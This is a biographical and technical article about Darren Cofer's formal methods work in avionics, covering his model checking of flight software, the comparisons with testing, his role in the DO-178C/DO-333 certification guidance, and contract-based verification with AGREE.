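# Darren Cofer: formal methods research at Rockwell Collins and Collins Aerospace

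## Education, employers and posts

Darren Cofer is an American engineer who develops formal methods for proving that aircraft software is safe. These are mathematical techniques for specifying a system and proving that it has stated properties. He worked for Honeywell in Minneapolis, then for Rockwell Collins, and is now a Principal Fellow, a senior technical rank, at its successor, Collins Aerospace, which makes avionics (the electronics aboard aircraft). According to his 2026 biography for the seL4 Summit, a conference about a high-security operating-system core, he has led many government-sponsored research programmes and sat on the committee that wrote DO-178C, the guidance that civil aviation authorities accept for airborne software.

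### How engineers show that aircraft software is safe

An airliner may not carry passengers until a regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, certifies that the aircraft and its systems meet safety requirements. Software is hard to certify. Engineers can measure how fast mechanical parts wear out, but a mistake in a program is present in every copy from the first day and may have no effect until a rare combination of inputs occurs. Regulators therefore examine how a company developed and checked its software as well as the finished product.

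DO-178C sets out what they look for. Developers write requirements, refine them into a design and then into code, and trace each piece of code back to a requirement. They derive tests from the requirements and, for more critical software, measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. If some code never ran, somebody has to explain why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. The aim is software that meets its requirements and has no unintended functionality, meaning behaviour not covered by any requirement. The amount of evidence depends on the harm a failure could do, from level A (a failure could be catastrophic) down to level E (no effect on safety).

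Testing runs the real program on chosen inputs, which has the great advantage of exercising everything, including the compiler's output and the processor. But a passed test is evidence about one case, and real systems have far too many cases to try them all.

A model checker automatically examines every reachable state of a design to see whether a property always holds. Miller, Whalen and Cofer illustrated this in *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (2010) with the control logic of a microwave oven, which has setup, cooking and suspended modes. The property to check is that the door is closed whenever the oven is cooking. Even this simple example has about 9.8 million reachable states. A tester who spent one second on each would need about 113 days, but the model checker found a failure in a few seconds.

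The tool reports a failure as a counterexample, a sequence of steps in which the property does not hold. The oven's counterexample had three steps. The oven is in setup mode; the user closes the door and presses start, with one unit of cooking time on the clock; the user opens the door, and the oven keeps cooking. The designers had allowed two transitions at that point, to count down the clock or to suspend cooking, and had given the countdown priority. With more time on the clock, the oven would have cooked with its door open until the time ran out. Miller and his co-authors swapped the priorities and reran the check, and the property held in every reachable state.

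Some model checkers store each state they visit. Symbolic model checkers instead use logical formulas to represent whole sets of states at once, which lets them handle far larger designs. Both kinds check only the model, and only for the properties that an engineer has specified.

In theorem proving, a person states a theorem about the system and builds a proof, usually with a good deal of effort, while a program checks that each step follows from the ones before. Because the argument is general, it can cover an unlimited number of cases, such as messages of any length, which simple enumeration of states cannot. Theorem proving requires skilled labour, however. A model checker needs little help once it has a model and a property, which is a large part of its appeal to industry.

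*Case Introduction* (2019), a Collins Aerospace slide deck on formal methods, says they could eliminate "some, but not all" testing. The slides base the business case mainly on cost, since formal methods can automate tedious reviews and catch defects before they require expensive rework.

### Austin: control by delay

Cofer came to formal methods from control theory. His public biographies mention undated work developing nuclear propulsion systems in the US Navy and list no degree before his doctorate. The Navy work probably came before the doctorate, since the later record leaves little room for it. The University of Texas at Austin's *Selected Publications* lists work Cofer wrote with Vijay Garg, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, from December 1992 onward, and Garg's curriculum vitae (2020) dates Cofer's doctorate to May 1995.

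Cofer's thesis, *Control and Analysis of Real-Time Discrete Event Systems* (1995), concerned systems that change only when a distinct event occurs, such as the completion of a job in a factory or the arrival of a message in a network. He considered systems in which the timing of events matters and a controller can act only by delaying certain events, which he called controllable.

For example, suppose a factory worker loads a part into a press at minute *s*, which could be as early as minute 0. The press takes 4 minutes and nobody can interrupt it, so it finishes at *f* = *s* + 4. Packing needs both the part and a box that arrives at minute 6, so it begins at *p* = max(*f*, 6). The controller can delay only the loading.

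Now suppose the factory's managers specify a range of acceptable times for each event:

- loading between minutes 0 and 3
- finishing between minutes 5 and 8
- packing between minutes 6 and 8

This specification is not controllable by Cofer's definition, which requires that uncontrollable events never carry the system outside the specification. Under it, the worker may load the part at minute 0, but the press then finishes at minute 4, which is too early, and by then the controller cannot prevent it. The remedy is to look for the largest controllable part of the specification. Here the controller must delay loading until minute 1. Loading between minutes 1 and 3 means finishing between minutes 5 and 7 and packing between minutes 6 and 7, all within the limits. If loading were also uncontrollable and always happened at minute 0, no part of the specification would be controllable.

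The thesis gives conditions under which such a best controllable behaviour exists. The factory's equations use only addition and maximum, and they become linear if maximum is treated as addition and addition as multiplication. This system is called max-algebra. It is idempotent, meaning that the maximum of a number and itself is the same number, so max(5, 5) = 5. Finite state machines, the usual model for systems without timing, obey linear equations with the same kind of structure. Control theorists already had a well-developed theory for those machines, and Cofer used the resemblance to build a corresponding one for timed systems.

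The approach also handles minimum gaps between events, which Cofer and Garg (1994), in *Supervisory control of timed event graphs*, treated as a second system running in step with the first. Suppose the factory wants at least 5 minutes between one loading and the next. If the first part is loaded at minute 1, the press is free again at minute 5, but the second loading has to wait until minute 6. This gap is easy to enforce because loading is controllable, but a gap of at least 5 minutes between loading and finishing is impossible because the press always takes 4.

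In the journal version, *Supervisory control of real-time discrete-event systems using lattice theory* (1996), Cofer and Garg recast the problem in terms of order. One schedule comes before another if none of its events happens later than in the other. Any two schedules can be combined into a third by taking the later time for each event, or the earlier time for each. A collection with this structure is a lattice, and known theorems about lattices yield the optimal schedules. *Supervision Localization of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (2013) lists Cofer and Garg's model among six notable approaches to real-time discrete-event systems.

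### Honeywell: schedulers, model checkers and patents

Cofer gave the university as his affiliation in October 1994. By December 1995, when he and Garg presented more of this work in *Control of event separation times in discrete event systems* (Cofer and Garg, 1995), he was at the Honeywell Technology Center in Minneapolis. Garg's curriculum vitae still lists him there as a principal research scientist, although that entry was long out of date by 2020.

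Cofer's avionics work was closely related to his thesis, because a processor's scheduler also decides when events may happen, and someone has to show that its decisions never break a timing rule. Cofer, Engstrom and colleagues (2000) studied this problem in DEOS, a Honeywell real-time operating system, in *Using model checking for verification of partitioning properties in integrated modular avionics*. Older aircraft tended to have a separate computer for each function. In integrated modular avionics, several applications share a processor, some much more important to safety than others. The scheduler must therefore guarantee time partitioning, which means that nothing one thread (a running strand of a program) does can take away processor time promised to another.

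Testing is difficult here because two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 different orders, and three such threads in more than five trillion. Cofer and his co-authors, who included John Penix and Willem Visser, reported that they could build expressive models of the DEOS scheduler at reasonable cost. They argued that model checking could cover more of these orders than testing feasibly could and find design errors earlier. They called the technique promising for checking the design of a partitioning algorithm, but such a check does not show whether the code follows the design.

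In a related experiment, Penix, Visser and colleagues (2000) tested whether the model checker Spin could find a subtle implementation error that Honeywell's ordinary review process had already found and fixed. Cofer was not an author of their paper, *Verification of time partitioning in the DEOS scheduler kernel*, though several of his colleagues were.

By then, the company had more than one project involving model checking. Cofer, Engstrom and colleagues (2001) presented *Applications of Model Checking at Honeywell Laboratories* at a specialist workshop in Toronto that May. In *Event-Triggered Environments for Verification of Real-Time Systems*, Cofer and Rangarajan (2003) again argued that formal verification could check behaviours that tests and simulations could not feasibly cover, this time including behaviour under fault conditions. That paper is the last dated source that lists Cofer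 at Honeywell.

Patent Leaderboard's *Darren Cofer* lists seven patents, all for Honeywell. Five concern object detection, and Cofer shares all five with Rida Hamza. The other two cover the automatic configuration of communications and a machine safety system with a "mutual exclusion zone". The safety patent was issued in August 2010, but Trea's *Darren Duane Cofer*, another patent listing, dates the application to December 2002, so the patent doesn't show that Cofer was still at Honeywell in 2010. Trea also lists a 2005 application for a scheduler of "anytime" tasks, which are computations that can stop early with a usable answer and improve it if they get more time. This application is closer to his research than any of the seven granted patents.

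### Rockwell Collins and its formal methods group

Cofer's biographies do not include the year he moved to Rockwell Collins. He moved sometime between the 2003 paper and February 2010, when he, Steven Miller and Michael Whalen published their article on the company's model-checking tools.

The company's formal methods group was already established when he joined. In *Rockwell Collins' Evolving FM Methodology*, Konrad Slind (2014), a member of the group, dated it to the early 1990s and put its size at about ten full-time people. The group worked on internal projects and competed for outside funding from bodies such as NASA and the Department of Defense. The team was small for a large avionics company, but employing that many specialists for two decades was a substantial commitment to a technique that most of industry avoided.

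In its early days the group relied heavily on theorem provers, especially two called PVS and ACL2. It applied PVS to the microcode (the lowest-level built-in instructions) of a company microprocessor, the AAMP5, and to a processor designed to run Java. It used ACL2 for a later chip, the AAMP7, which the National Security Agency certified at a very high level of security. Matthew Wilding led the machine-checked verification of that chip's separation kernel, the layer that keeps programs from interfering with one another, according to DARPA's profile *Matthew Wilding*. (DARPA is the US military's advanced research agency.)

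Proofs like these were impressive but hard to repeat on ordinary projects. In an article in the magazine *ERCIM News*, Cofer, Whalen and Miller gave four reasons why industry had made little use of formal methods: the cost of building a separate model for the analysis, the difficulty of keeping that model consistent with a changing design, unfamiliar notations, and tools that could not handle problems of industrial size. Much of Cofer's work at Rockwell Collins went into removing these obstacles, beginning with software that translated engineers' own design models into input for a model checker.

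The group was called the Trusted Systems Group and later the Trusted Methods Group. Slind's slides of January 2014 use the earlier name, and Cofer still used it after the company had become Collins Aerospace, in the biography for his talk *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale*. According to Wilding's DARPA profile, he managed the "trusted methods group" before he left in March 2022, and Florida Tech's profile *Dr. Janet Liu* lists Liu as a senior manager of the Trusted Methods Group. The name had probably changed by early 2022, though Wilding's profile may use a later name for an earlier period.

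Cofer's employer began as Collins Radio and later became Rockwell Collins. In 2018 the conglomerate United Technologies bought Rockwell Collins and combined it with its aerospace systems business to form Collins Aerospace. United Technologies merged with the defence company Raytheon in 2020, and the parent is now called RTX. Cofer stayed with the business through the acquisition and merger and continued his line of research.

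Cofer was a principal systems engineer at the Rockwell Collins Advanced Technology Center and led a team in HACMS, a DARPA project on hack-resistant vehicles, according to an undated biography for a talk called *Designing-in Cyber Security*. Slind described HACMS work as current in January 2014. By 2021 Cofer was a Fellow at Collins Aerospace, according to AIAA's *Darren Cofer*, a speaker biography from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. By August 2024 he was a Principal Fellow, according to the NRC's *Darren Cofer*, a biography on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, which lists his current interest as the assurance of systems based on artificial intelligence and machine learning. He was still a Principal Fellow in 2026.

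## Checking flight software designs with Steven Miller and Michael Whalen

At Rockwell Collins, Cofer worked on model checking with Steven Miller and Michael Whalen. The three published their article on it in February 2010. Miller was then a principal software engineer at the company's Advanced Technology Center in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. Whalen, who had also worked at the center, was program director of the University of Minnesota's Software Engineering Center.

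They had already written up one project with Bruce Krogh of Carnegie Mellon University and Walter Storm of the aircraft maker Lockheed Martin. That paper, *Integration of Formal Analysis into a Model-Based Software Development Process* (Whalen, Cofer and colleagues, 2008), lists Cofer at Rockwell Collins. It came out of a July 2007 workshop, so he had probably joined the company by then.

### Earlier proofs and checks

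The group's first large experiment took place in 1993 and 1994, while Cofer was still a doctoral student. As Miller wrote in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, NASA paid the research institute SRI International to help Rockwell Collins verify the microcode of the AAMP5 processor with the theorem prover PVS. The engineers described the chip twice, once as a programmer sees it and once at the level of its registers and internal units. To show that the two descriptions agreed, they had to prove for each instruction that running the microcode and then translating the result into the programmer's terms gave the same answer as translating first and then applying the instruction.

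They finished proofs for 11 of the chip's 209 instructions, at about 308 hours each, counting all the project's hours. The proofs exposed both errors that the company had planted in the microcode as a test. The engineers had already found two genuine errors while writing the programmer's description. When the team repeated the exercise on a simpler processor, the AAMP-FV, the time fell to about 38 hours per instruction, partly because the team could reuse earlier work and the chip's designers had learned to write PVS.

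Miller concluded that a first attempt is a poor guide to later costs and that writing a separate model by hand was expensive. The later AAMP7 proof had the same drawback, since reviewers had to compare a handwritten model with the microcode line by line.

The group then tried model checking with the University of Minnesota. In *Proving the Shalls*, Miller, Tribble and colleagues modelled part of a flight guidance system, which compares an aircraft's position, speed and attitude with the desired ones and generates pitch and roll commands. They studied its mode logic, which decides which flight modes are active. Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues (2016) describe one finding from that study in *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations*. An uncontroversial requirement was that pressing the heading switch should select heading mode if it was not already selected, but the model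 checker found that another event at the same moment could override the switch.

The first product Rockwell Collins checked with a model checker was the mode logic of the FCS 5000, a flight control system for business and regional jets. According to Miller (2009), in *Bridging the Gap Between Model-Based Development and Model Checking*, the mode logic had 36 modes and 488 transitions. Each diagram was easy to follow alone, but changes in one affected others. For example, the lateral "Approach" mode had to be active before the vertical one could be. The team found 26 errors in a very early specification, 17 of them with the model checker. Engineers judged that testing and inspection could have missed 13 of those 17 and would probably have missed one more.

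Cofer's name is not on the group's publications about any of these projects.

### From an engineer's diagram to a model checker

By this time, many avionics engineers were drawing their control logic as block diagrams in tools such as Simulink and SCADE, which could simulate the diagrams on a desktop computer and generate code from them. Such a diagram is already close to a formal specification. With support from NASA's Aviation Safety Program, Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built software to translate these diagrams into the languages of model checkers and theorem provers. Cofer helped to describe and apply this framework, but the work on its early development was published without him.

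The first step turns the diagram into Lustre, a formal language that engineers using the tools never need to see. SCADE produces Lustre directly, while a Simulink model passes through additional software. The models are synchronous, meaning that at each step they read all their inputs, compute their new state and outputs as one indivisible action, and wait for the next step. Simulink has no complete formal definition, so the translator accepts only constructs it can translate unambiguously.

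The software then rewrites the Lustre version in a series of passes, each bringing it closer in form to the target language without changing its meaning. Because the result of every pass is still valid Lustre, the developers could run the ordinary Lustre checking tools on it to look for mistakes in the translator. A simple translation into the programming language C takes about a dozen passes, and an optimised one for the symbolic model checker NuSMV takes more than sixty. A final step prints the result in the target language. The targets include the model checkers NuSMV, SAL and Prover and the theorem provers PVS and ACL2.

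The intermediate passes also remove redundant state. Miller and colleagues reported that these optimisations cut NuSMV's time on one model from over 29 hours to less than a second.

The microwave oven example from their article went through the same steps. In NuSMV's notation, the safety property is AG(Cooking -> Door_Closed), where AG means "in every reachable state". Most of the oven's 9.8 million states come from two numbers, the cooking time entered and the time remaining, each from 0 to 639. Multiplying 640 × 640 by the three modes and the eight combinations of start button, clear button and door gives 9,830,400.

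The counterexample showed that the oven kept cooking with its door open, but not why. Miller and his co-authors found the faulty priority by replaying the counterexample's steps in the Reactis simulator. The framework can convert any counterexample into a script for this simulator, so engineers can investigate a failure in their own diagram without reading the model checker's output. In the production models the authors examined, few counterexamples were longer than a few steps.

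Automatic translation removed much of the work of building a separate model and much of the risk that the model would no longer match the design. Engineers who changed a diagram several times a day could also rerun every check after each change, when mistakes were still easy to fix. The results still depended on the translator giving each block the same meaning as the code generator did.

### The cockpit display manager

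The largest of these applications was to the ADGS-2100, a Rockwell Collins display system for airliners. Its Window Manager controls which information appears on each cockpit screen. If a component fails, the Window Manager must select the most critical information and route it from a working source to a suitable screen, so a logic error could leave pilots without data they need. Whalen, John Innis, Miller and Lucas Wagner wrote the NASA report on the work, *ADGS-2100 Adaptive Display and Guidance System Window Manager Analysis* (2006). Cofer later co-wrote summaries of it.

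The design contained 16,117 basic Simulink blocks in five components that the team could check separately. One requirement was that every available display unit show some application. For a simplified version with two screens, the engineers turned this into two properties, under each of which an available screen could not be blank. They checked 563 properties in all and corrected 98 errors in early versions of the design.

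Published counts of the properties differ. Whalen and colleagues gave 573, and Cofer, Whalen and Miller gave 593 in their *ERCIM News* article. The best-supported figure is 563, because Miller's breakdown by component adds up to it.

That breakdown also shows that the number of states is a poor predictor of where errors will be. The component with the fewest reachable states, about 9.8 billion, contained 56 of the 98 errors. It was also by far the largest diagram, with two thirds of the blocks. The component with the most states, about 1.5 × 10³⁷, contained eight errors.

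At first, specialists spent several hours adjusting each version of the design by hand before they could translate it. By the end, translation was automatic and took a few minutes, and NuSMV checked each property in roughly 20 seconds. The product's own engineers began writing properties, then eventually took over the checking and ran it several times a day. This is good evidence that model checking could work outside a research group, at least for logic with only on/off values and short lists of options.

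In slides also called *Lessons from Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, Miller (2012) added that no Window Manager errors had turned up in the field. This is encouraging, but it can't be attributed to model checking alone because the software also went through ordinary testing.

### A contest with testing

The US Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored a project called Certification Technologies for Advanced Flight Critical Systems (CerTA FCS), which, unlike the Window Manager project, had a comparison group. Cofer co-wrote the main paper on its first phase. A team at Lockheed Martin tested part of the flight control software for an unmanned aircraft, while a team at Rockwell Collins checked the same part with NuSMV. Both teams started from identical models and requirements and communicated only through one Lockheed Martin engineer.

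Both teams checked the redundancy manager, which compares readings from sets of three duplicate sensors, identifies failed sensors and combines the remaining readings into one value. The model-checking team wrote 62 properties and found 12 errors, while the testing team found none.

Whalen and colleagues explained one of the errors in detail. A sensor "miscompares" when its reading differs too much from those of the other two sensors, which agree with each other. The requirement was that a single miscompare must not cause the software to declare a sensor failed, since a brief glitch doesn't mean the sensor has broken. But the design used one counter for all three sensors. Suppose the limit is five miscompares in a row. If sensor A miscompares four times and then sensor B miscompares once, the counter reaches five and the software declares B failed. Giving each sensor its own counter fixed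 the error.

A tester would need to think of this sequence, in which the second sensor goes wrong just as the count reaches the limit. The model checker explores every sequence, and NuSMV could check all 62 properties in about seven minutes.

The result has often served as evidence that model checking beats testing, and Miller and colleagues reported that both teams considered model checking more cost-effective for finding design errors. The comparison calls for caution because the project chose the redundancy manager for logic that suited NuSMV. Storm (2009) also acknowledged in *Toward Practical Formal Analysis of Flight Control Systems in a Model-Based Development*, his account from Lockheed Martin's side, that the testing was a demonstration and not a full test programme.

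Of the 12 errors, Lockheed Martin rated four at severity 3 and two at severity 4. Only severities 1 and 2 can affect flight safety. Two more errors led to changes in the requirements, one was redundant, and three concerned requirements that the demonstration software did not yet implement.

Storm estimated that a comprehensive test programme would probably have found both severity 4 errors and one of the four severity 3 errors. By that estimate, the clearest advantage of model checking was that it found three errors that full testing would probably have missed, none of them a danger to flight. That is a smaller advantage than twelve to nil, but still useful. The errors tended to involve intermittent failures, or several failures in quick succession, which are very hard to test for.

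The accounts also differ on effort. The 2010 article gives the testers' time as "almost half as much" as the model checkers', but Miller had written "almost half again as much" in 2009, which means nearly 50 percent more. The 2009 wording is almost certainly right, because it agrees with two other accounts. Storm's figures give 60 percent of the total effort to testing and 40 percent to model checking, and Cofer, Whalen and Miller wrote in *ERCIM News* that model checking took one-third less time. The 2010 article probably dropped the word "again".

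These figures leave out the time spent preparing the tools. Model checking took 399.8 hours in all, but the team would have to repeat only about 130 hours of that work on each new project. Most of the rest went into extending the translator to handle Lockheed Martin's models. The comparison also excluded similar one-time work by the testers. A company starting from nothing would therefore need much more time than the comparison suggests.

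The second round took much less work. Lockheed Martin later supplied a modified sensor design with ten additional requirements, and the team prepared and checked it in about eight hours. Six of the new properties failed, all because of a single mistake in the logic.

### Floating-point numbers, assumptions and missing properties

In the second phase of CerTA FCS, the team tried to check software that was harder to analyze. The Effector Blender calculates commands for an aircraft's six control surfaces by repeatedly manipulating a matrix of floating-point numbers, which is how computers usually represent fractional quantities. NuSMV cannot handle such numbers, so the team used Prover instead. But Prover could handle real numbers only in linear arithmetic, and much of the blender's arithmetic was nonlinear. Treating the values as ideal real numbers would also have hidden errors that occur when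 a result is too large or too small for the computer to represent.

As a workaround, the team scaled the values and converted them to integers. This made the analysis possible but lost precision, so the results were unsound, meaning a property could pass the check and still fail in the real design. For example, if the conversion rounded values down to the nearest eighth, a command of 1.10 and an upper limit of 1.05 would both become 1, and the check would miss the violation. If the model checker did report an error, however, the engineers could confirm it in the original model.

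The blender's requirements covered its behaviour together with the aircraft, but a model of both was too large for Prover. The team instead checked only that each of the six commands stayed within limits that the software calculated as it ran. Even this required them to divide the blender into small parts, check these with Prover and combine the results in proofs by hand. They corrected five design errors, along with several potential errors that defensive features elsewhere in the design had masked. The work was useful for debugging but did not prove the blender correct. Miller later suggested giving each component a contract to make such combined proofs easier.

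A check can also mislead when the arithmetic is simple. Model checkers often report failures that could never happen in flight because they try inputs the real environment would not produce. Engineers can rule these out by stating assumptions about the environment, but Whalen and colleagues warned that this is dangerous. If one assumption requires a signal to be on and another requires it to be off, no state satisfies both, and every property passes automatically. Assumptions can also be too narrow and exclude situations the aircraft may meet.

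As a precaution, they ran the first checks with no such assumptions. If a failure depended on an abnormal input, they preferred to make the design handle it, and they added an assumption only when they saw no good way to do so. They cited the Ariane 5 rocket as a warning. Its engineers had reused control software from Ariane 4 that relied on an assumption about sideways velocity, which the new rocket violated shortly after lift-off.

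The hardest limit to remove is that nobody knows when a list of properties is complete. Testers can measure how much of the code their tests exercise, but Miller and colleagues knew of no comparable measure for properties. In their experience, checking a few properties revealed errors, and checking more properties revealed more errors. The 62 properties for the redundancy manager specified only part of its required behaviour. Storm also listed the adequacy of the properties as an open question, and he regarded testing and model checking as complementary.

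### The economic case

In *Model Checking* (2010), Cofer gave three reasons for using these tools: greater assurance, lower cost and help in meeting certification objectives. In a 2012 conference talk, he argued that the aerospace industry was much more likely to adopt model checking to save money than to gain assurance. Verification accounted for a large share of software costs, and a design error is far cheaper to correct before anyone has built and tested the code.

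Storm estimated that a full test facility, including equipment, staff, building and power, cost about $1,259 an hour, and that a defect found during testing cost 15 times as much to fix as one found during design. On those figures, catching even a few errors during design could save enough to pay for many hours of model checking.

There is less evidence of savings on whole projects. Mats Heimdahl and colleagues wrote that Rockwell Collins had saved significant amounts because its code had very few faults when it reached testing and so needed little rework. They also found few publications with unbiased evidence that formal verification was cost-effective. Heimdahl was one of Miller and Whalen's partners in the Minnesota work, so his favourable view of the company's experience is not fully independent.

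A survey by Rockwell Collins suggests that cost was not the main obstacle. In *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, Davis (2013) presented interviews with 31 people at nine US aerospace organisations, including NASA, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration. The interviewers asked what was preventing wider use of formal methods and received 120 responses. The related poster, *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (2013), breaks them down:

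| Barrier | Responses |
|---|---|
| Education | 27 |
| Tools | 20 |
| Industrial environment, such as project schedules | 16 |
| Engineering, such as uncertain requirements | 11 |
| Certification | 11 |
| Misconceptions | 11 |
| Scalability | 10 |
| Evidence of benefits | 8 |
| Cost | 6 |

The survey results do not refute Cofer, because the survey covered what held companies back and he was discussing what would persuade them to start. Some of the other barriers also involve money, since training takes time and, in seven responses, the barrier was that decision makers saw no advantage over testing. But the answers suggest that a company needs more than a good business case. It also needs people who can use the tools, and the tools must fit its existing process.

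The sample of 31 people was small and favourable to formal methods. The organisers chose people who had experience of formal methods or a known interest in them, and 11 worked for Rockwell Collins. Eighteen said their organisations had increased their use of formal methods over the previous five years, which may not have been typical of the industry.

Certification was a particular difficulty for aerospace. Some respondents complained that regulators gave no credit for formal methods, so a company could prove a property and still have to run all the usual tests. Rockwell Collins had taken no certification credit for the verification work that Heimdahl and colleagues reviewed. In his 2012 talk, Cofer expected the newly published DO-178C guidance to change the economics by allowing formal methods to satisfy some certification objectives.

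## Certification guidance and proofs about whole systems

Cofer had helped write the guidance he expected so much from. Its predecessor, DO-178B, mentioned formal methods only as a possible alternative to the usual techniques, so a company that wanted to submit a proof first had to persuade the regulator to accept it. Joyce recounted in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) that Airbus managed this for the A380 airliner, though apparently not easily.

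SC-205, the committee that revised the standard, first met in March 2005. It assigned formal methods to a subgroup of about 25 people from aircraft makers, suppliers, regulators and research institutes. Duncan Brown of Aero Engine Controls and Kelly Hayhurst of NASA chaired the subgroup. Joyce, another member, lists Cofer and Whalen as the Rockwell Collins members. The subgroup's work became DO-333, the formal methods supplement, which came out with DO-178C in late 2011.

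### What a proof can replace

DO-333 defines a formal method as a formal analysis of a formal model. The model's notation must have a mathematically defined meaning. The analysis must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when the property might be false. The integer version of the Effector Blender in CerTA FCS would therefore not qualify.

*Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, described the subgroup's draft in 2010. Formal analysis can replace conventional reviews of requirements, design and source code for many objectives. It can establish that each level complies with the one above, that requirements do not contradict one another, and that algorithms behave as specified. It is especially useful for requirements that contain "always" or "never", which a finite set of tests cannot in general verify. People must still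 judge whether a requirement added during design is justified.

They must also check that the formal version of a requirement is conservative, meaning that whatever is true of it is also true of the original. In essence, Joyce's example is a power supply that inputs *x* and *y* can each switch on and input *z* switches off. If an engineer leaves *y* out of the model and keeps the power off from *z* until the next *x*, an analysis can "prove" that the power stays off during that time, which is false because *y* could switch it on. A conservative model would let the power come back on at any time after *z*. Fewer properties can be proved in that model, but all of them hold for the real supply.

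The compiled program is the hardest part to cover with proofs. Most proofs are about source code, but the aircraft runs compiled code, so a company must also show that the compiler preserved the properties proved. Formal analysis can check a few properties of the compiled program directly, such as its longest possible running time. But Brown and colleagues wrote that testing would remain mandatory and would be the main way to verify compiled code.

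Proofs also need a substitute for measuring which parts of the code the tests exercised, since a proof doesn't run any code. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, described the four tasks that DO-333 sets instead:

- prove each requirement for all cases, and justify every assumption in the proof
- show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output
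- show that no output of the code depends on an input that it should not depend on
- look for code that matches no requirement, by review or some other analysis that is not formal

The second task partly solves the problem that nobody knows when a list of properties is complete. It can reveal an input for which nobody specified a response, but not a whole function that the designers forgot. Moy and Ledinot acknowledged that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement.

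Joyce had a more practical worry, that a company that proved most of a component's requirements and tested the rest might have to do almost as much testing as before. The subgroup had concluded that, for any one component, engineers could practically establish coverage either by proof or by testing, but not by a mixture.

According to Moy and Ledinot, Airbus nevertheless reduced its total effort by replacing some tests of individual functions with proofs on the A400M, A380 and A350, largely because the proofs were easier to repeat during maintenance. Their co-authors included an Airbus engineer, so this is the company's own assessment, but it is based on production aircraft.

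### Case studies, and the trouble with trusting tools

In 2012 NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to show companies and regulators how to use the new supplement. Cofer and Miller produced the main result, which they also published as a conference paper in 2014. According to NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, their three studies all used a two-channel flight guidance system, and each applied a different kind of analysis. One used theorem proving and another model checking.

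The remaining study used abstract interpretation, which analyses a program without carrying out all its calculations. For example, a tool might track only the range within which each variable must lie. If the range of a divisor includes zero, the tool warns of a possible division by zero. The range may include values the program never produces, so some warnings are false alarms, but a sound tool will not miss a real error of the kind it checks for.

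The three studies covered different aspects of the guidance system. For each, Cofer and Miller assembled evidence that a company could submit for the verification objectives in DO-178C. They noted that each technique could also serve other objectives at other stages of development. They did not attempt a full certification, so the studies show what a company could submit but do not establish that a regulator would accept it.

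Regulators also need a reason to trust a tool's results. A model checker with a bug may approve a faulty design, so certification processes generally require companies to qualify their tools, as Cofer explained in a talk titled *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015). Few formal methods tools had gone through qualification. Between 2014 and 2016, Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa carried out a simulated qualification of the model checker Kind 2, which is available as an example in NASA's *DO-330 Case Studies*. The study also considered proof certificates, which are records of the model checker's reasoning. A much simpler program checks these records, so the company has to trust only that program.

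### Proof by contracts

While SC-205 was finishing its work, Cofer was also extending model checking from single components to whole systems. He was Rockwell Collins's principal investigator on META, a DARPA programme to improve the design of complex systems, according to the biography with his talk *Formal Methods and DO-178C* (Cofer, 2012). He worked with Miller and Andrew Gacek at the company, Whalen at the University of Minnesota, and Lui Sha at the University of Illinois, who developed reusable design patterns.

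In *Compositional Verification of Architectural Models* (2012), Cofer, Gacek and colleagues analysed whole systems by giving each component a contract, a statement of what it assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. Avionics companies already write and verify detailed requirements for each component, and these can serve as the guarantees. The team also considered two existing methods. Putting the full design of every component into one model soon makes the model too large to check, while replacing each component with a simplified description risks that the description will come to differ from the real design.

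Suppose the output of component A is the input of component B:

| | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Component A | input below 10 | output below 20 |
| Component B | input below 20 | output below 35 |
| Whole system | input below 10 | output below 35 |

The proof of the system's guarantee starts with an input below 10. That input satisfies A's assumption, so A's output is below 20. A's output then satisfies B's assumption, so B's output, which is also the system's output, is below 35. The proof does not depend on how A and B work internally.

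If A guaranteed only an output below 25, it could output 22, which B's contract does not cover. B's contract would then no longer limit its output, and the proof would fail. The real system might still be safe, since A may never produce 22 or B may handle it well, but the contracts would not prove it. The engineers must either show that A meets the stronger guarantee or redesign B to accept any input below 25.

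Contracts can also relate an output to an input. In an example from *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (Cofer, Backes and colleagues, 2016), component A guarantees an output less than twice its input. Component B takes A's output as its input and guarantees an output less than that input plus 15. Suppose the system's input is below 10, and a third component adds the two outputs to give a total that must be below 50. If all values are whole numbers, the system's input is at most 9, A's output at most 17 and B's at most 31, so the total is at most 48. If fractions are possible, an input of 9.9 allows outputs of 19.7 and 34.6, which total 54.3. The limit of 50 can therefore be proved for whole numbers but has a counterexample when fractions are allowed, so engineers must be sure that the model represents numbers as the real software does.

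Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota automated this reasoning in a tool called AGREE, the Assume-Guarantee Reasoning Environment. Engineers describe the system in AADL, a standard language for the hardware, software and connections of embedded systems, and attach contracts to the components. AGREE translates the annotated model into Lustre, the language the group had used for its earlier model checking. To prove a property, a model checker shows that it holds for the first few steps, and that whenever it has held for that many steps in a row, it also holds at the next. If the proof fails, AGREE reports a counterexample.

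The reasoning can continue down through every layer of the system. Engineers must verify the lowest-level components, which have no parts of their own, by other means, such as model checking or tests. If one of these components does not meet its contract, any higher-level proof that relies on that contract fails to establish its conclusion.

Dividing a system model by contracts can greatly reduce computing time. For the controller of a drug infusion pump, Cofer and colleagues reported that a single model of the whole system had yielded only 12 of 19 proofs after more than an hour, while the version divided by contracts took 4 minutes 33 seconds. They also found errors while turning English requirements into contracts, before running the model checker. In other cases, analysis showed that a component's requirements were impossible to satisfy. They acknowledged that some requirements are hard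 to divide among components, because a requirement for the whole system may include details that belong to one small part.

### Arguments tied to the design

Some important claims are hard to express as contracts. Engineers often justify them with an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence and smaller claims support a main claim. *Resolute*, by Gacek, Backes, Cofer, Slind and Whalen, describes a language for building such arguments from an AADL model.

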